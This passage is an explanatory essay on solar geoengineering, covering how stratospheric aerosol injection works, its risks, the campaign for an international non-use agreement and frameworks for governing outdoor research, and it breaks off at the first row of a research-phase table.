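# Solar geoengineering governance and the problem of unilateral deployment

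## What stratospheric aerosol injection is and how it came to be discussed openly

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification or solar radiation management (SRM), is the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth. The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which releases reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above the weather. No state has tried it on a scale that would change the climate. Published estimates put the direct cost at a few tens of billions of dollars a year for each degree of cooling, which one large economy could pay, and the effects would reach every country. The political question is therefore who may decide to start, and what everyone else could do if an actor started without them. Much of the disagreement over that question depends on the physics.

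### How the particles cool the planet

Clouds, airborne particles and the Earth's surface already reflect about 30% of incoming sunlight back to space, and SAI would raise that share slightly. In the version researchers have modelled most, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up. Over roughly a month, the gas reacts with hydroxyl radicals, short-lived and highly reactive molecules in the air, and turns into sulphuric acid. The acid condenses into fine droplets. If they are small enough, they scatter sunlight efficiently, sending part of it back to space.

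Stratospheric winds carry the droplets around the hemisphere within a few months. Large numbers reach the other hemisphere only if they are released near the equator. The droplets sink out of the stratosphere after one to two years, according to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Similar particles near the ground last only days or weeks, so a tonne of sulphur does far more cooling in the stratosphere, which is the reason for releasing it there.

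An SAI programme would mask warming only while the flights continued, and carbon dioxide lasts much longer than the droplets do. About a fifth of any amount emitted today will still be in the air in a thousand years. Nobody could know at the start how long the flights would have to continue, because that depends on future emissions and on how sensitive the climate turns out to be. The Royal Society briefing mentions many decades, or even centuries.

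Model studies suggest that 1 °C of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, a large but not absurd quantity. By one estimate, delivering it would require about 1,800 take-offs a day with 15 tonnes aboard each aircraft, compared with around 650 take-offs a day at London Heathrow. Today's large aircraft can reach the stratosphere only at high latitudes, where it begins at a lower altitude, and particles released there fall out sooner. The US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, therefore rates the delivery technology as immature in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026).

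Doubling the dose would produce less than double the cooling, because the droplets collide and merge, and bigger ones reflect less light per tonne and sink faster. Estimates of the cooling from a given dose also vary. In a comparison of five models, injecting 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year changed the Earth's energy balance by 0.8 to 2 watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide that people have added since pre-industrial times changes it by about 2.3 in the other direction. Whoever began such a programme would be unable to predict the effect of the first year's dose to within a factor of two.

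Marine cloud brightening is the other method with a serious research literature. Ships or other platforms would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean. The extra particles give water more surfaces to condense on, so the cloud has more and smaller droplets and reflects more light. Exhaust from ordinary ships does the same by accident, leaving bright streaks in the cloud. The salt washes out within days, so the cooling stays patchy. In some conditions, added particles can darken a cloud instead. Current sprayers also fall well short of what a global programme would need. For these reasons, the debate about one actor changing everyone's climate is mostly about SAI.

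### What a volcano can and cannot show

The best natural evidence that sulphur in the stratosphere cools the planet quickly comes from Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which erupted in June 1991 and put 10 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The usual figure for the global average cooling that followed is about 0.5 °C. The Royal Society gives a peak of 0.3 to 0.5 °C by mid-1992, and *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026), written for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives 0.2 to 0.6 °C. Natural swings in temperature make the cooling hard to measure exactly, but nobody in the field disputes that it happened.

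Pinatubo cannot show how the climate would respond to decades of injection, because an eruption is a single pulse. Land cools soon afterwards, but the ocean cools so slowly that the droplets are gone before it has fully responded. A sustained programme would keep adding sulphur to droplets already aloft, making them larger and less efficient, an effect that a single eruption does not reproduce. Eruptions also reveal little about how years of SAI might alter El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather across the world. They are mainly useful for checking whether models reproduce the spread, chemistry and cooling that instruments recorded. Evidence about effects that eruptions cannot test comes from the models themselves.

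### What SAI leaves untouched, and what it puts at risk

SAI does not address the cause of warming. Carbon dioxide would keep accumulating for as long as people emitted it, and the oceans would keep absorbing it and becoming more acidic, which harms shell-forming and reef-building life. The Royal Society therefore treats SAI as at best a supplement to cutting greenhouse gas emissions. It finds that a globally coordinated deployment, with similar amounts of aerosol in each hemisphere, could lower average temperature and so reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. The risks depend on how an actor deploys SAI.

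No SAI design wholly avoids ozone loss. Sulphate droplets provide surfaces on which chlorine from old refrigerants and spray cans destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. The droplets also absorb heat and warm the stratosphere, which changes its chemistry and winds. After Pinatubo erupted, global ozone temporarily fell by about 2.5%. Modelling suggests that SAI could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, though the harm should shrink as the old chlorine disappears. It is unclear whether ozone in the tropics would rise or fall. Reflective, an organisation that catalogues open questions about SAI, cites a comparison in which three models disagreed.

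SAI also reduces rainfall, because reflecting sunlight takes energy away from the surface and less water evaporates. Per degree of cooling, it reduces global rainfall more than an equivalent cut in greenhouse gases would. No dose can therefore restore both the temperature and the rainfall of an earlier climate, and a programme that restored the temperature would leave the world somewhat drier on average. Which regions would be drier is much harder to predict. Two leading models, each holding global temperature near 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels with SAI, produced clearly different maps of rainfall. Part of the difficulty comes from the warming of the lower stratosphere over the tropics, which Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues (2026), in *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection*, link to regional changes in surface temperature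 and rainfall.

The effect of cooling only one hemisphere is better understood and more alarming. A belt of heavy rain circles the Earth near the equator and feeds the monsoons. If only one hemisphere cools, the belt shifts towards the warmer one. Volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere have been a leading cause of drought in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, and a northern SAI programme could also cause drought and ruin harvests there. In models, cooling the north also reduces the number of North Atlantic storms, while cooling the south increases it. A state on the North Atlantic could therefore benefit from northern cooling that would hurt the Sahel. Injecting similar amounts in both hemispheres, for example at 30° north and 30° south, largely avoids the shift, but requires an actor able and willing to do it.

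The last main risk is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if a large SAI programme ended suddenly and nobody resumed it. At least half of the masked warming would return within ten years and most of the rest within another decade. If SAI had been masking as little as 0.4 °C, the planet would then warm faster than it has in recent decades, too fast for many ecosystems to adapt. An interruption of a few months or even a year should do little damage as long as the flights start again. The severity of the shock depends on how much warming the programme masks, so some researchers favour "peak-shaving", a modest and temporary use of SAI while mitigation and carbon dioxide removal catch up.

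Poulin found little research on how stratospheric aerosol injection would affect human health or on how plants and animals would fare under slightly dimmer, more diffuse light.

### From rainmaking to an open debate

People tried to change the weather long before they thought of cooling the planet. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer, a chemist at General Electric, dropped dry ice into a cloud over Massachusetts and watched snow fall from it. Colleagues soon found that silver iodide worked too, and cloud seeding became a business and a government programme in several countries. Unlike solar geoengineering, cloud seeding tries to draw rain or snow out of particular clouds, and its effects are local and brief. The two are easy to confuse, and even Poulin at one point gives "cloud seeding" as another name for marine cloud brightening.

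The US military took an early interest in weather modification. From 1967 to 1972, the Air Force secretly seeded monsoon clouds over Vietnam and Laos, hoping to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnamese supply routes to mud. The operation's exposure helped bring about the 1977 ENMOD treaty against hostile uses of environmental modification. The episode also made people suspicious of anyone who proposed to modify the weather or climate.

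The idea of reflecting sunlight entered climate policy almost at the start. In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers suggested spreading reflective particles across the oceans to counteract the greenhouse effect, according to the political scientist Ina Möller in SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026), a collection of expert recollections. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko proposed putting sulphate in the stratosphere in 1974. The US Environmental Protection Agency considered that option in 1983 and found it too uncertain. In a 1992 report, the US National Academy of Sciences devoted a section to geoengineering and argued that it might be cheaper and easier to coordinate than broad emission cuts.

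Yet most climate scientists avoided the subject. Several contributors to the SRM360 collection use the word "taboo". Another contributor, the climate modeller Ben Kravitz, read every paper ever published on geoengineering in a couple of days when he entered the field in 2007. Scientists stayed away mainly because of a worry about politics. Physics World reported in 2009 that some feared talk of a remedy would encourage complacency about emissions.

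Paul Crutzen was well placed to start an open discussion. He had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on how ozone forms and breaks down, so his concern for the stratosphere was hard to doubt. *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006) starts from a dilemma over air pollution. Sulphate from burning fossil fuels contributes to hundreds of thousands of premature deaths a year, but it also reflects sunlight and offsets part of the warming, so cleaning the air saves lives but heats the planet. Crutzen reasoned that because sulphur lasts one to two years in the stratosphere and about a week lower down, a few per cent of the amount put there would give similar cooling without most of the harm to lungs.

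Crutzen relied on an earlier calculation that attributed 4.5 watts per square metre of cooling to the 6 million tonnes of Pinatubo's sulphur that remained aloft after six months, or 0.75 watts per million tonnes. At that rate, replacing the cooling lost to cleaner air, which he put at 1.4 watts, would require a standing load of 1.9 million tonnes of sulphur, and offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 4 watts, would require 5.3 million. These estimates were optimistic because he scaled down linearly from a single eruption, and sustained injection does not follow that linear relationship. By his rule, 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, which contain 10 million tonnes of sulphur, would produce at least 7.5 watts of cooling, but the five models mentioned above gave 2 at most.

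In the essay, Crutzen argued for research rather than deployment. He wanted computer modelling first and small atmospheric tests only if the results justified them, and he cautioned that nobody had predicted the ozone hole. He thought deployment would need proof of a net benefit, and that the option must not excuse weak climate policy. But he called the political response to emissions "grossly disappointing", wrote that research on such schemes "should not be tabooed", and described the hope that emission cuts would make them unnecessary as "a pious wish". He also saw it as an advantage that people could stop the injections at short notice and let the atmosphere recover within a few years. That is fair for a small or recent programme, but suddenly stopping a large one that was masking the effect of high emissions would cause rapid warming, known as termination shock.

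In *Geo-engineering in vogue…*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2006) noted that the journal had taken the unusual step of printing the essay with commentaries by other scientists. He also warned in BioEd Online's *Should we flood air with sulphur* that people who wanted to do nothing about greenhouse gases would seize on the idea. Crutzen expected it to take 20 years of intensive international research before anyone could use it.

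How much the essay changed is open to dispute. Publications multiplied after it, and scientists involved at the time credit Crutzen with making the subject respectable. Möller points out that interest was already growing by 2003 and 2004, with workshops and reports from the US National Research Council, Britain's Tyndall Centre and the US Defense Department. She thinks these may have mattered as much. The two accounts are compatible, because institutions had already begun to look at the idea and an essay by a Nobel laureate made it easier for other scientists to do so publicly.

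Three years later the Royal Society published the first major assessment of the subject, *Geoengineering the climate* (2009). The Society preferred removing carbon dioxide, which treats the cause of warming but works slowly, to reflecting sunlight, which works fast but leaves the cause in place. Among the reflective methods, it judged stratospheric aerosols feasible, quick and probably cheap, but had serious doubts about their effect on ozone. John Shepherd, who chaired the study, said in the accompanying announcement, *Stop emitting CO2 or geoengineering could be our only hope* (2009), that if the world wanted a "Plan B", research on the methods and their governance had to begin at once. *Geoengineering the climate* also suggested that the hardest problems might be social, ethical, legal and political rather than technical.

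There are three positions on those problems. Supporters of a non-use agreement want states to commit never to deploy solar geoengineering, and to refuse to fund it, permit outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. Others would allow research under public rules but keep deployment barred, so that any later decision on whether to deploy is an informed one. A smaller group supports deployment, either as an option kept ready for an emergency or starting soon at a low dose that is raised gradually.

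## The case for an international non-use agreement

The campaign for a non-use agreement began in January 2022, when sixteen scholars asked governments to halt the development of solar geoengineering before anyone could use it. *Solar geoengineering* (Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, 2022) set out the full argument. A shorter open letter, *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* (Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, 2022), invited other academics to sign. The group was alarmed by "normalization", the gradual acceptance of solar geoengineering as an ordinary part of climate policy. They saw it in research programmes and expert reports, including a 2021 report in which the US National Academies recommended that the United States set up its own research programme.

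### What signatory states would promise

The proposal contains five commitments. A state that signed would stop its funding agencies from supporting the development of solar geoengineering technology, at home or through international institutions. It would ban outdoor experiments in areas under its jurisdiction. It would refuse patents, including patents on supporting equipment such as aircraft refitted to release aerosols. It would promise not to deploy the technology even if somebody else developed it. It would object to any move by an international body to establish solar geoengineering as a policy option, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science.

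The effect on computer modelling is less clear. Biermann and colleagues say the agreement would leave "atmospheric or climate research as such" alone and would cover only work explicitly aimed at planetary solar geoengineering, which governments could recognise from grant applications. A study of how volcanic sulphur spreads could go ahead, but a study of the best latitudes for injecting sulphur might lose its public funding, though the five commitments would not make it illegal. The group also expects widespread promises of non-use to reduce the incentive for further research, and counts this as an advantage.

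The 2022 proposal left open whether to allow exceptions, for instance for local methods that make surfaces more reflective, and whether the agreement should be a permanent ban or a temporary moratorium. The campaign has since taken a firmer line. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *This Initiative* gives the campaign's aim as a global ban.

A coalition of willing governments could start the agreement, and it would bind only them. Biermann and colleagues think that if the European Union, the African Union and a few other developing countries signed, they could form voting majorities in international institutions. Foundations, universities and companies would notice, and funding for the technology would dry up even in countries that stayed out.

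The group cites as precedents the moratorium on mining in Antarctica, the ban on ozone-depleting substances, limits on dumping waste at sea, and the prohibitions on biological and chemical weapons. The closest precedent is the restriction of ocean iron fertilisation, which means scattering iron in the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. States restricted it under the London Protocol on marine dumping and the Convention on Biological Diversity. The group adds that decades of medical and chemical research since the weapons prohibitions show that such bans do not stifle science.

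These precedents support a ban on use better than they support all five commitments. The 1991 protocol that bans mining in Antarctica exempts scientific research. The parties to the London agreements restricted ocean fertilisation in 2008 but let legitimate research continue subject to assessment, and by then scientists had run about a dozen experiments in the open sea. The biological weapons ban also failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty in 1972 and then built a large secret weapons programme.

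### Why the authors think nobody could govern it fairly

The argument for ruling out use entirely starts from the limits of what anyone can learn about the risks before deployment. The group's open letter says that the risks "can never be fully known". Its longer article more cautiously reports deep disagreement about whether anyone could fully understand the risks beforehand, or later show that SAI had caused a particular drought.

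Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist who contributed to IPCC assessments for nearly three decades, argues for non-use in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) because no small test can reveal what solar geoengineering would do to the climate as a whole, and a test large enough to reveal it would amount to deployment. This is largely right. One aircraft releasing a little sulphur could show how droplets form and grow, but not what would happen to a monsoon, and the leading models disagree about rainfall. Nobody can fully know the effects of another half a degree of warming either, so uncertainty alone does not settle which risk to take. A great deal therefore depends on who would make the choice.

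Biermann and colleagues are mainly concerned about who would control stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Anyone running an SAI programme would have to keep deciding where to inject, how much to cool, how long to continue and who should pay for any harm. They hold that every country should share control of these decisions because every country would feel the effects. They think the poorest countries, which are the most vulnerable to side effects, need more than consultation and should have a collective veto they can enforce. They see little sign that the states able to build the technology would hand over that much power.

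No existing institution meets this standard. The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, but its decisions are not binding. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has a narrow mandate, and in 2019 the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a resolution that asked only for an assessment of geoengineering. The Security Council can enforce its decisions, but any of its five permanent members can veto action against itself. A commission of experts would not solve the problem either, because states would be disagreeing about values and about who should bear the risk, which modelling cannot settle. Biermann and colleagues conclude that fair deployment would need new organisations with powers that no world body has ever had.

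This is a strong argument that any deployment in the near future would be unfair. It does not show that deployment would be impossible, since a powerful state could take advantage of the same weak institutions to go ahead alone, a prospect the paper calls "frightening". The proposed remedy also faces a difficulty, because if states cannot agree on how much to cool the planet, it is not obvious why they could agree to abstain. Part of the answer is that abstaining is simpler. States would not need to choose a temperature, run a joint programme or set up a compensation fund, and a coalition could begin without the rest. But stopping a powerful state that refused to join would take enforcement power that, according to the paper, does not exist.

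Current climate policy also fails this standard. Poor countries have no veto over the emissions that are warming them, and some researchers argue that solar geoengineering could relieve suffering those emissions cause. Biermann and colleagues reply that one cannot achieve climate justice by serving one part of it and violating another. Someone who thinks unchecked warming would be the greater injustice could accept everything they say about institutions and still reject a non-use agreement.

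### Whether research leads to use

The last part of the argument is a slippery slope, in which research leads to "locking in" solar geoengineering. Biermann and colleagues worry that a research programme employs people, attracts investors and produces official assessments, each of which creates a group with something to lose if the work stops. They also fear that debates among experts in a few rich countries could become a kind of informal governance without poorer countries' consent. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Solar geoengineering for profit* discusses a more recent example, the $60 million that Politico reported in October 2025 the startup Stardust Solutions would receive from investors, who will eventually want the company to find a customer.

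Cloud seeding and the atomic bomb fit the pattern. Cloud seeding went from its first experiment to secret wartime use in 21 years. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan months later.

Other programmes were abandoned. From 1962 to 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide. It closed after researchers found that unseeded hurricanes went through the same changes as seeded ones, so they could not attribute those changes to the seeding. This is only mildly reassuring about SAI, because Stormfury ended when nobody could show that the method worked, whereas SAI would almost certainly cool the planet.

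The United States has abandoned technologies that it spent years developing. Between 1961 and 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission's Project Plowshare set off 27 nuclear tests to develop explosives for digging harbours and releasing natural gas. The explosions moved earth and freed gas, and a weapons laboratory and several energy companies had a stake in the work. The programme still ended in 1977, after public opposition, high costs and customers' unwillingness to buy slightly radioactive gas. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, after the country had spent 26 years developing them, and ordered the stockpile destroyed.

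A few hand-picked cases cannot show how often research leads to use, but they do show that it doesn't always, even when the technology works and has powerful backers. They do not rule out a weaker version of the slippery-slope argument, that research makes a later decision to deploy easier and quicker. How dangerous that is depends on who controls the decision. Solar geoengineering experiments that opponents stopped, such as the balloon flight that Harvard researchers planned in Sweden, do not help settle whether research leads to deployment, because nobody knows what would have followed them.

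### From an open letter to official positions

The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Who opposes solar geoengineering* (2026) reports that more than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed the letter by January 2026. The campaign now counts over 630 signatories. More than 2,000 civil society organisations have endorsed it.

The African Ministerial Conference on the Environment (AMCEN) was the first large group of governments to take up the idea, at its August 2023 meeting in Addis Ababa. In paragraph 15 of their decision on climate change, the ministers express concern about the promotion of solar geoengineering and call for "a global governance mechanism for non-use" (AMCEN, *Report of the meeting of the nineteenth session*, 2023). Two campaigners who welcomed the decision, Antia and Solanki (2023), conceded that it "isn't yet a unanimous African position".

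In November 2023 the European Parliament called on the European Commission and the member states to initiate an international non-use agreement. Parliament cited the precautionary principle and the lack of both evidence that solar geoengineering is safe and "a full global consensus on its acceptability", according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Statements of Public Agencies*. This wording is more conditional than the open letter's, since evidence and consensus could in principle emerge.

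The African position helped block a Swiss proposal for an expert group on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in February 2024. The African states wanted a non-use mechanism instead, and Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu supported them. Switzerland withdrew its proposal, and Josh Horton, who studies the politics of solar geoengineering at the University of Chicago, considers African resistance a key reason, though not the only one.

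Germany's Environment Agency followed in December 2024, favouring an international non-use agreement in addition to existing rules. It rejected both the use and the development of solar geoengineering, even as an emergency option or a bridge to lower emissions. This endorsement is not wholly independent of the campaign, because Dirk Messner, who co-wrote the original proposal with fifteen others, gave the agency as his affiliation.

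African ministers went further in July 2025. Meeting in Nairobi, they declared their "unequivocal rejection" of SAI and other forms of solar geoengineering and called for a non-use agreement. They also wanted a UN General Assembly resolution, according to *African Leadership Rejects Solar Geoengineering at AMCEN20* (2025) by ETC Group, a campaign group that attended. But they did not endorse outright bans or prohibit research, funding or patents, as SRM360 noted in *African Ministers Reject SRM* (2025). The ministers therefore adopted the campaign's name for the agreement and its opposition to use, but not its full list of commitments. Aarti Gupta, another of the sixteen authors, counts close to sixty countries in the Global South that have called for a non-use agreement "or a similar mechanism", but they too may not support every commitment on that list.

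Official bodies took different positions in 2026. In May, UNEP published a working paper that found solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change but treated continued research under global oversight as prudent. The campaign welcomed the finding but rejected the case for more research. In November, days after the UN climate conference in Antalya closed without agreeing its main decision, an international group led by the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and including Gupta and Cramer published a longer reply. They argue that more research cannot resolve disputes that do not come from a lack of knowledge, and that taking part in discussions about research does not give a country power over deployment. So far the campaign has won declarations and resolutions, but no treaty.

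### Objections and replies

The proposal split climate researchers, as Legal Planet's *Should there be a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2023) reported. Many who doubt that deployment could ever be justified still want more research, and they object mostly to the commitments on funding, experiments and international discussion.

Critics often object that voluntary bans restrain only those who would have been careful anyway. Biermann and colleagues accept that the agreement would bind only its signatories, but they expect it to work through reputation and money as well as law, with scientists avoiding a discredited field and funders leaving it. That could well deter a university or a foundation, but it would do less to deter a desperate large state, which could pay for SAI itself and would mainly need suitable aircraft. The ban on public funds would also not affect a company with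 its own investors, and a company that could not obtain patents would have more reason to keep its methods secret.

In the main scholarly reply to the proposal, Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) object that rejecting public research and consultation in advance would deprive future policy-makers of knowledge and capability. If somebody did deploy, other governments would be less able to judge the consequences. Supporters of non-use answer that ordinary climate science would continue and that no safe experiment could supply the missing knowledge. This answer is convincing for outdoor tests of global effects, but weaker for modelling. Much of what is known about the danger of one-sided cooling to the Sahel comes from computer models, and a Sahelian government would want that information to object to somebody else's plan. If the funding commitment covered such studies, it would weaken the countries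 the agreement is meant to protect.

Critics also dispute whom the campaign represents. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told SRM360 that the African statements of 2025 repeated the claims of a few campaign groups and appeared to ignore a growing body of African research. He added that two of those groups had celebrated the statements nearly two weeks before they were final. Gupta sees the statements as political leadership from the countries most exposed to climate change. Only three of the sixteen authors in 2022 worked at institutions in Africa or the Caribbean, but African ministers have now taken a similar position at two successive conferences. Governments can borrow a campaign's language because they agree with it. Hosea Patrick, who studies African perceptions of solar geoengineering at McMaster University, finds the ministers'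 stance understandable but still thinks research is essential so that Africa is not left behind.

The remaining dispute is over whether to rule out solar geoengineering permanently. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues defend doing so with the precautionary principle, which they read as ordinarily restraining an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. Any programme able to produce such evidence for solar geoengineering would impose the risks it was meant to assess, so they conclude that precaution requires non-use. Others have reached the opposite conclusion from the same principle. As *Geoengineering, the precautionary principle and the search for climate safety* (2025) points out, people first proposed geoengineering as a precaution, a measure to hold in reserve against dangerous warming.

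The stricter reading offers no way to lift the ban, however hot the planet becomes, because it requires evidence while holding that nobody can safely obtain it. A moratorium with stated conditions for lifting it would avoid this problem, and the 2022 proposal left room for one. Parson thinks governments might calm fears of reckless or unilateral action by jointly declaring that they will not pursue "use", meaning interventions large enough to affect the climate significantly. The Centre for Future Generations, in *From moratorium to mandate*, also accepts a moratorium on deployment but insists that it must not become a moratorium on research.

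## The case for research under rules while deployment stays barred

Many people who want research under public rules, with deployment barred for now, share the non-use campaign's doubts about whether anyone could govern deployment fairly. Unlike the campaign, they regard ignorance as a danger in itself, because a government could face the decision to deploy in a crisis whether or not anyone had prepared for it.

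### Why supporters want to know more

The argument starts from the failure to hold warming to 1.5 °C. *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes passing that level as virtually certain. Even if every government fully carried out the national plan it submitted before the 2025 UN climate conference, warming would reach about 2.4 °C. The Royal Society puts the chance of exceeding 3 °C by 2100 at more than one in three under current policies. As the planet gets hotter, some government becomes more likely to look for a quick way to cool it.

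A government that acted in a hurry could make avoidable mistakes, such as injecting sulphur in only one hemisphere and drying out the Sahel. Jim Haywood, a lead author of the Royal Society's 2025 briefing, told the University of Exeter that deployment "without due diligence" could make regional climates worse.

The knowledge would also help governments that never intend to deploy judge another state's programme. After a drought, for example, their scientists would have to separate the programme's effects from natural variability. A country without such experts would have to rely on figures from the state running the programme, and most poor countries are close to that position now. The Degrees Initiative, which funds solar geoengineering research in developing countries, has supported 39 projects in 23 of them with a little over $3 million, while a single British programme has about 25 times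 as much.

Supporters also fear that hostility to open research would drive the work into secrecy. Shuchi Talati founded the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), a US nonprofit that works on the field's governance. In *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025), she predicts that companies or militaries would then develop the technology without public oversight. She also reports that some scientists already wonder whether to be less open. This is the weakest part of the case, because private investors have put money into SAI while public programmes were running, so open research evidently does not prevent secret research. Open research does give outsiders a way to check a company's claims.

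In February 2023, scientists responded to the non-use campaign with two open letters making the case for research. More than 110 signed a letter supporting more research on aerosol methods, and more than 140 signed a call for balance in research and assessment, according to the timeline in DSG's *Examining the Rules, Risks, and Realities of Solar Geoengineering Governance*. An advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council, however, recommended banning outdoor experiments because it expects solar geoengineering to violate the rights to food and water. DSG replied that a human rights analysis must also consider the consequences of failing to learn about the technology.

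Almost all the research has used computer models. Supporters of outdoor experiments want to release about a kilogram of particles, far less than an aircraft emits on one flight, and measure how the particles form, grow and disperse. Talati points out that such tests can also show what would not work. The tests pose little direct danger, and the dispute is mostly about what they would lead to.

### What the frameworks require and who enforces them

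Since 2009, scientists and policy specialists have written several sets of rules for this research. The oldest in common use are the Oxford Principles, which a group of academics submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry that year. The five principles call on governments to regulate geoengineering as a public good and involve the public in decisions. They also call for open disclosure of research and results, independent assessment of impacts, and governance before deployment. They are not legally binding, and nobody enforces them.

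In 2010, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California tried to turn such ideals into guidelines for scientists. The guidelines cover safety, openness, and environmental and ethical concerns. They are voluntary, so scientists have to enforce them themselves.

In 2021, the US National Academies proposed that research and its governance develop together, with periodic assessments and ways for the public and other interested groups to take part. The rules could then tighten or relax as knowledge grew. The Academies can only advise, so enforcement would fall to agencies that fund the research and can attach conditions to their grants.

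The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society that does not license research, published an ethical framework in October 2024. Its five principles are responsible research, holistic climate justice, inclusive public participation, transparency, and informed governance. Erbach, drawing on the Royal Society's work, reports that by then there was broad agreement on general principles but no settled way to put them into practice.

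The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform would set common rules for the research institutions that join it. AGU (2026) announced it in February 2026 with DSG, the Indian think tank CEEW and the US environmental group NRDC, and planned the official launch for July. Members would follow a charter with "red lines" they must not cross. They would publish their plans, funding sources and conflicts of interest, and could obtain an independent scientific review if no public agency offered one. Projects affecting Indigenous peoples would need their free, prior and informed consent, meaning agreement that a community gives without pressure, in advance and with full knowledge of the plans. The requirements would be lighter for a modelling study than for an outdoor release.

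The platform's founders, writing for SRM360, argue that every new project currently invents its own governance, and that one team's failure damages the rest. They chose a voluntary scheme because they consider formal international rules unlikely soon. DSG's *The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance platform* describes the platform as neither a regulator nor a permitting authority. An institution that stayed out would lose only some credibility. Talati accepts that the field needs a structure that "enforces standards", but finds no international body able or willing to provide it.

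### How an outdoor test gets approved in Britain

A funder can enforce rules by withholding money. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs high-risk research, does this in its £56.8 million Exploring Climate Cooling programme. The programme supports 22 teams, and ARIA says five of its projects include outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* sets out the approval process.

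A team must first show that its experiment is small, releases nothing toxic, and will have effects that either disappear within 24 hours or are fully reversible. It must also identify the people the experiment might affect and the permits it needs. ARIA then pays for a consultation in which residents can help redesign the test, and it puts the experiment on hold if local support is too weak. After an independent environmental and legal assessment, the plan goes to ARIA's programme staff and then to an outside oversight committee.

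The committee asks whether the knowledge justifies an outdoor experiment, whether the design keeps risk low enough, and whether the team has properly involved local people and considered the wider effects on society. It can send a plan back for changes but has no final veto. ARIA's chief executive, who is accountable to Parliament, makes the decision. ARIA publishes the committee's advice before an approved experiment begins and must explain any departure from it. Committee members may criticise the decision in public.

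A project to thicken Arctic sea ice has been through the process. The Centre for Climate Repair, with £9.9 million from ARIA, pumps seawater from beneath the ice and spreads it on top, where it freezes. Thicker ice might survive the summer and keep reflecting sunlight. The committee sent its recommendations on 9 December 2025, and ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the money nine days later in a letter, *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025).

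Gur was satisfied that Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq, the two Canadian communities where the work would take place, had given free, prior and informed consent, but he attached conditions. ARIA's staff had to commission an independent check that the project complied with all relevant laws and Indigenous rights, and use their "very best efforts" to consult two larger Inuit organisations before the experiments started. The team had to tell residents how they could withdraw consent and how it would record dissent, including from Elders. The trials had begun by January 2026, according to the newsletter *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)* (2026).

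The process gave residents more protection than the law alone might have, but it also left room for judgement. ARIA's published procedure puts the legal assessment before the committee's review, whereas Gur approved the funding on condition that an independent legal check would follow. The consent of the two communities was enough for the project to proceed, and ARIA treated the agreement of the larger Inuit bodies as something to build over time.

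An SAI test would have more trouble meeting the same rules. If a team released one kilogram of sulphur dioxide from a balloon at 20 kilometres, the resulting droplets would stay up for a year or more, and nobody could collect them. ARIA could approve the test only by reasoning that a kilogram is too little to have a meaningful effect. Sulphur dioxide is also toxic, which seems to rule it out altogether. A harmless mineral powder would avoid that objection but would reveal less about sulphur, the material that most models assume. In its description of one funded project, quoted by SRM360, ARIA ruled out releasing any materials into the stratosphere.

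The committee is only partly independent. ARIA selected the first members and pays them £575 a day, for about a day a month, whatever they recommend, according to ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025). Piers Forster, who co-chairs the committee, works at the University of Leeds, which receives money from the programme, though he took no part in the proposals or funding decisions. Talati and Arunabha Ghosh, the head of CEEW, both sit on the committee, and their organisations helped found the governance platform, which ARIA hopes to be the first institution to adopt. ARIA discloses the members' interests, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but some of the people who write the rules also judge how well the largest public funder follows them. The committee has said it does "not exist to legitimise this programme", according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*.

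ARIA also controls only the research it funds. A company or foreign agency running the same experiment with its own money would not need the committee's approval.

### Where a test becomes deployment

Small tests cannot answer the largest questions, so a continuing research programme would eventually need larger tests. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out a possible full sequence of tests for sulphur.

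| Phase | Main question | Time | Cost | Expected reduction in uncertainty about cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Foundational knowledge | What can existing evidence show? | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | No figure |
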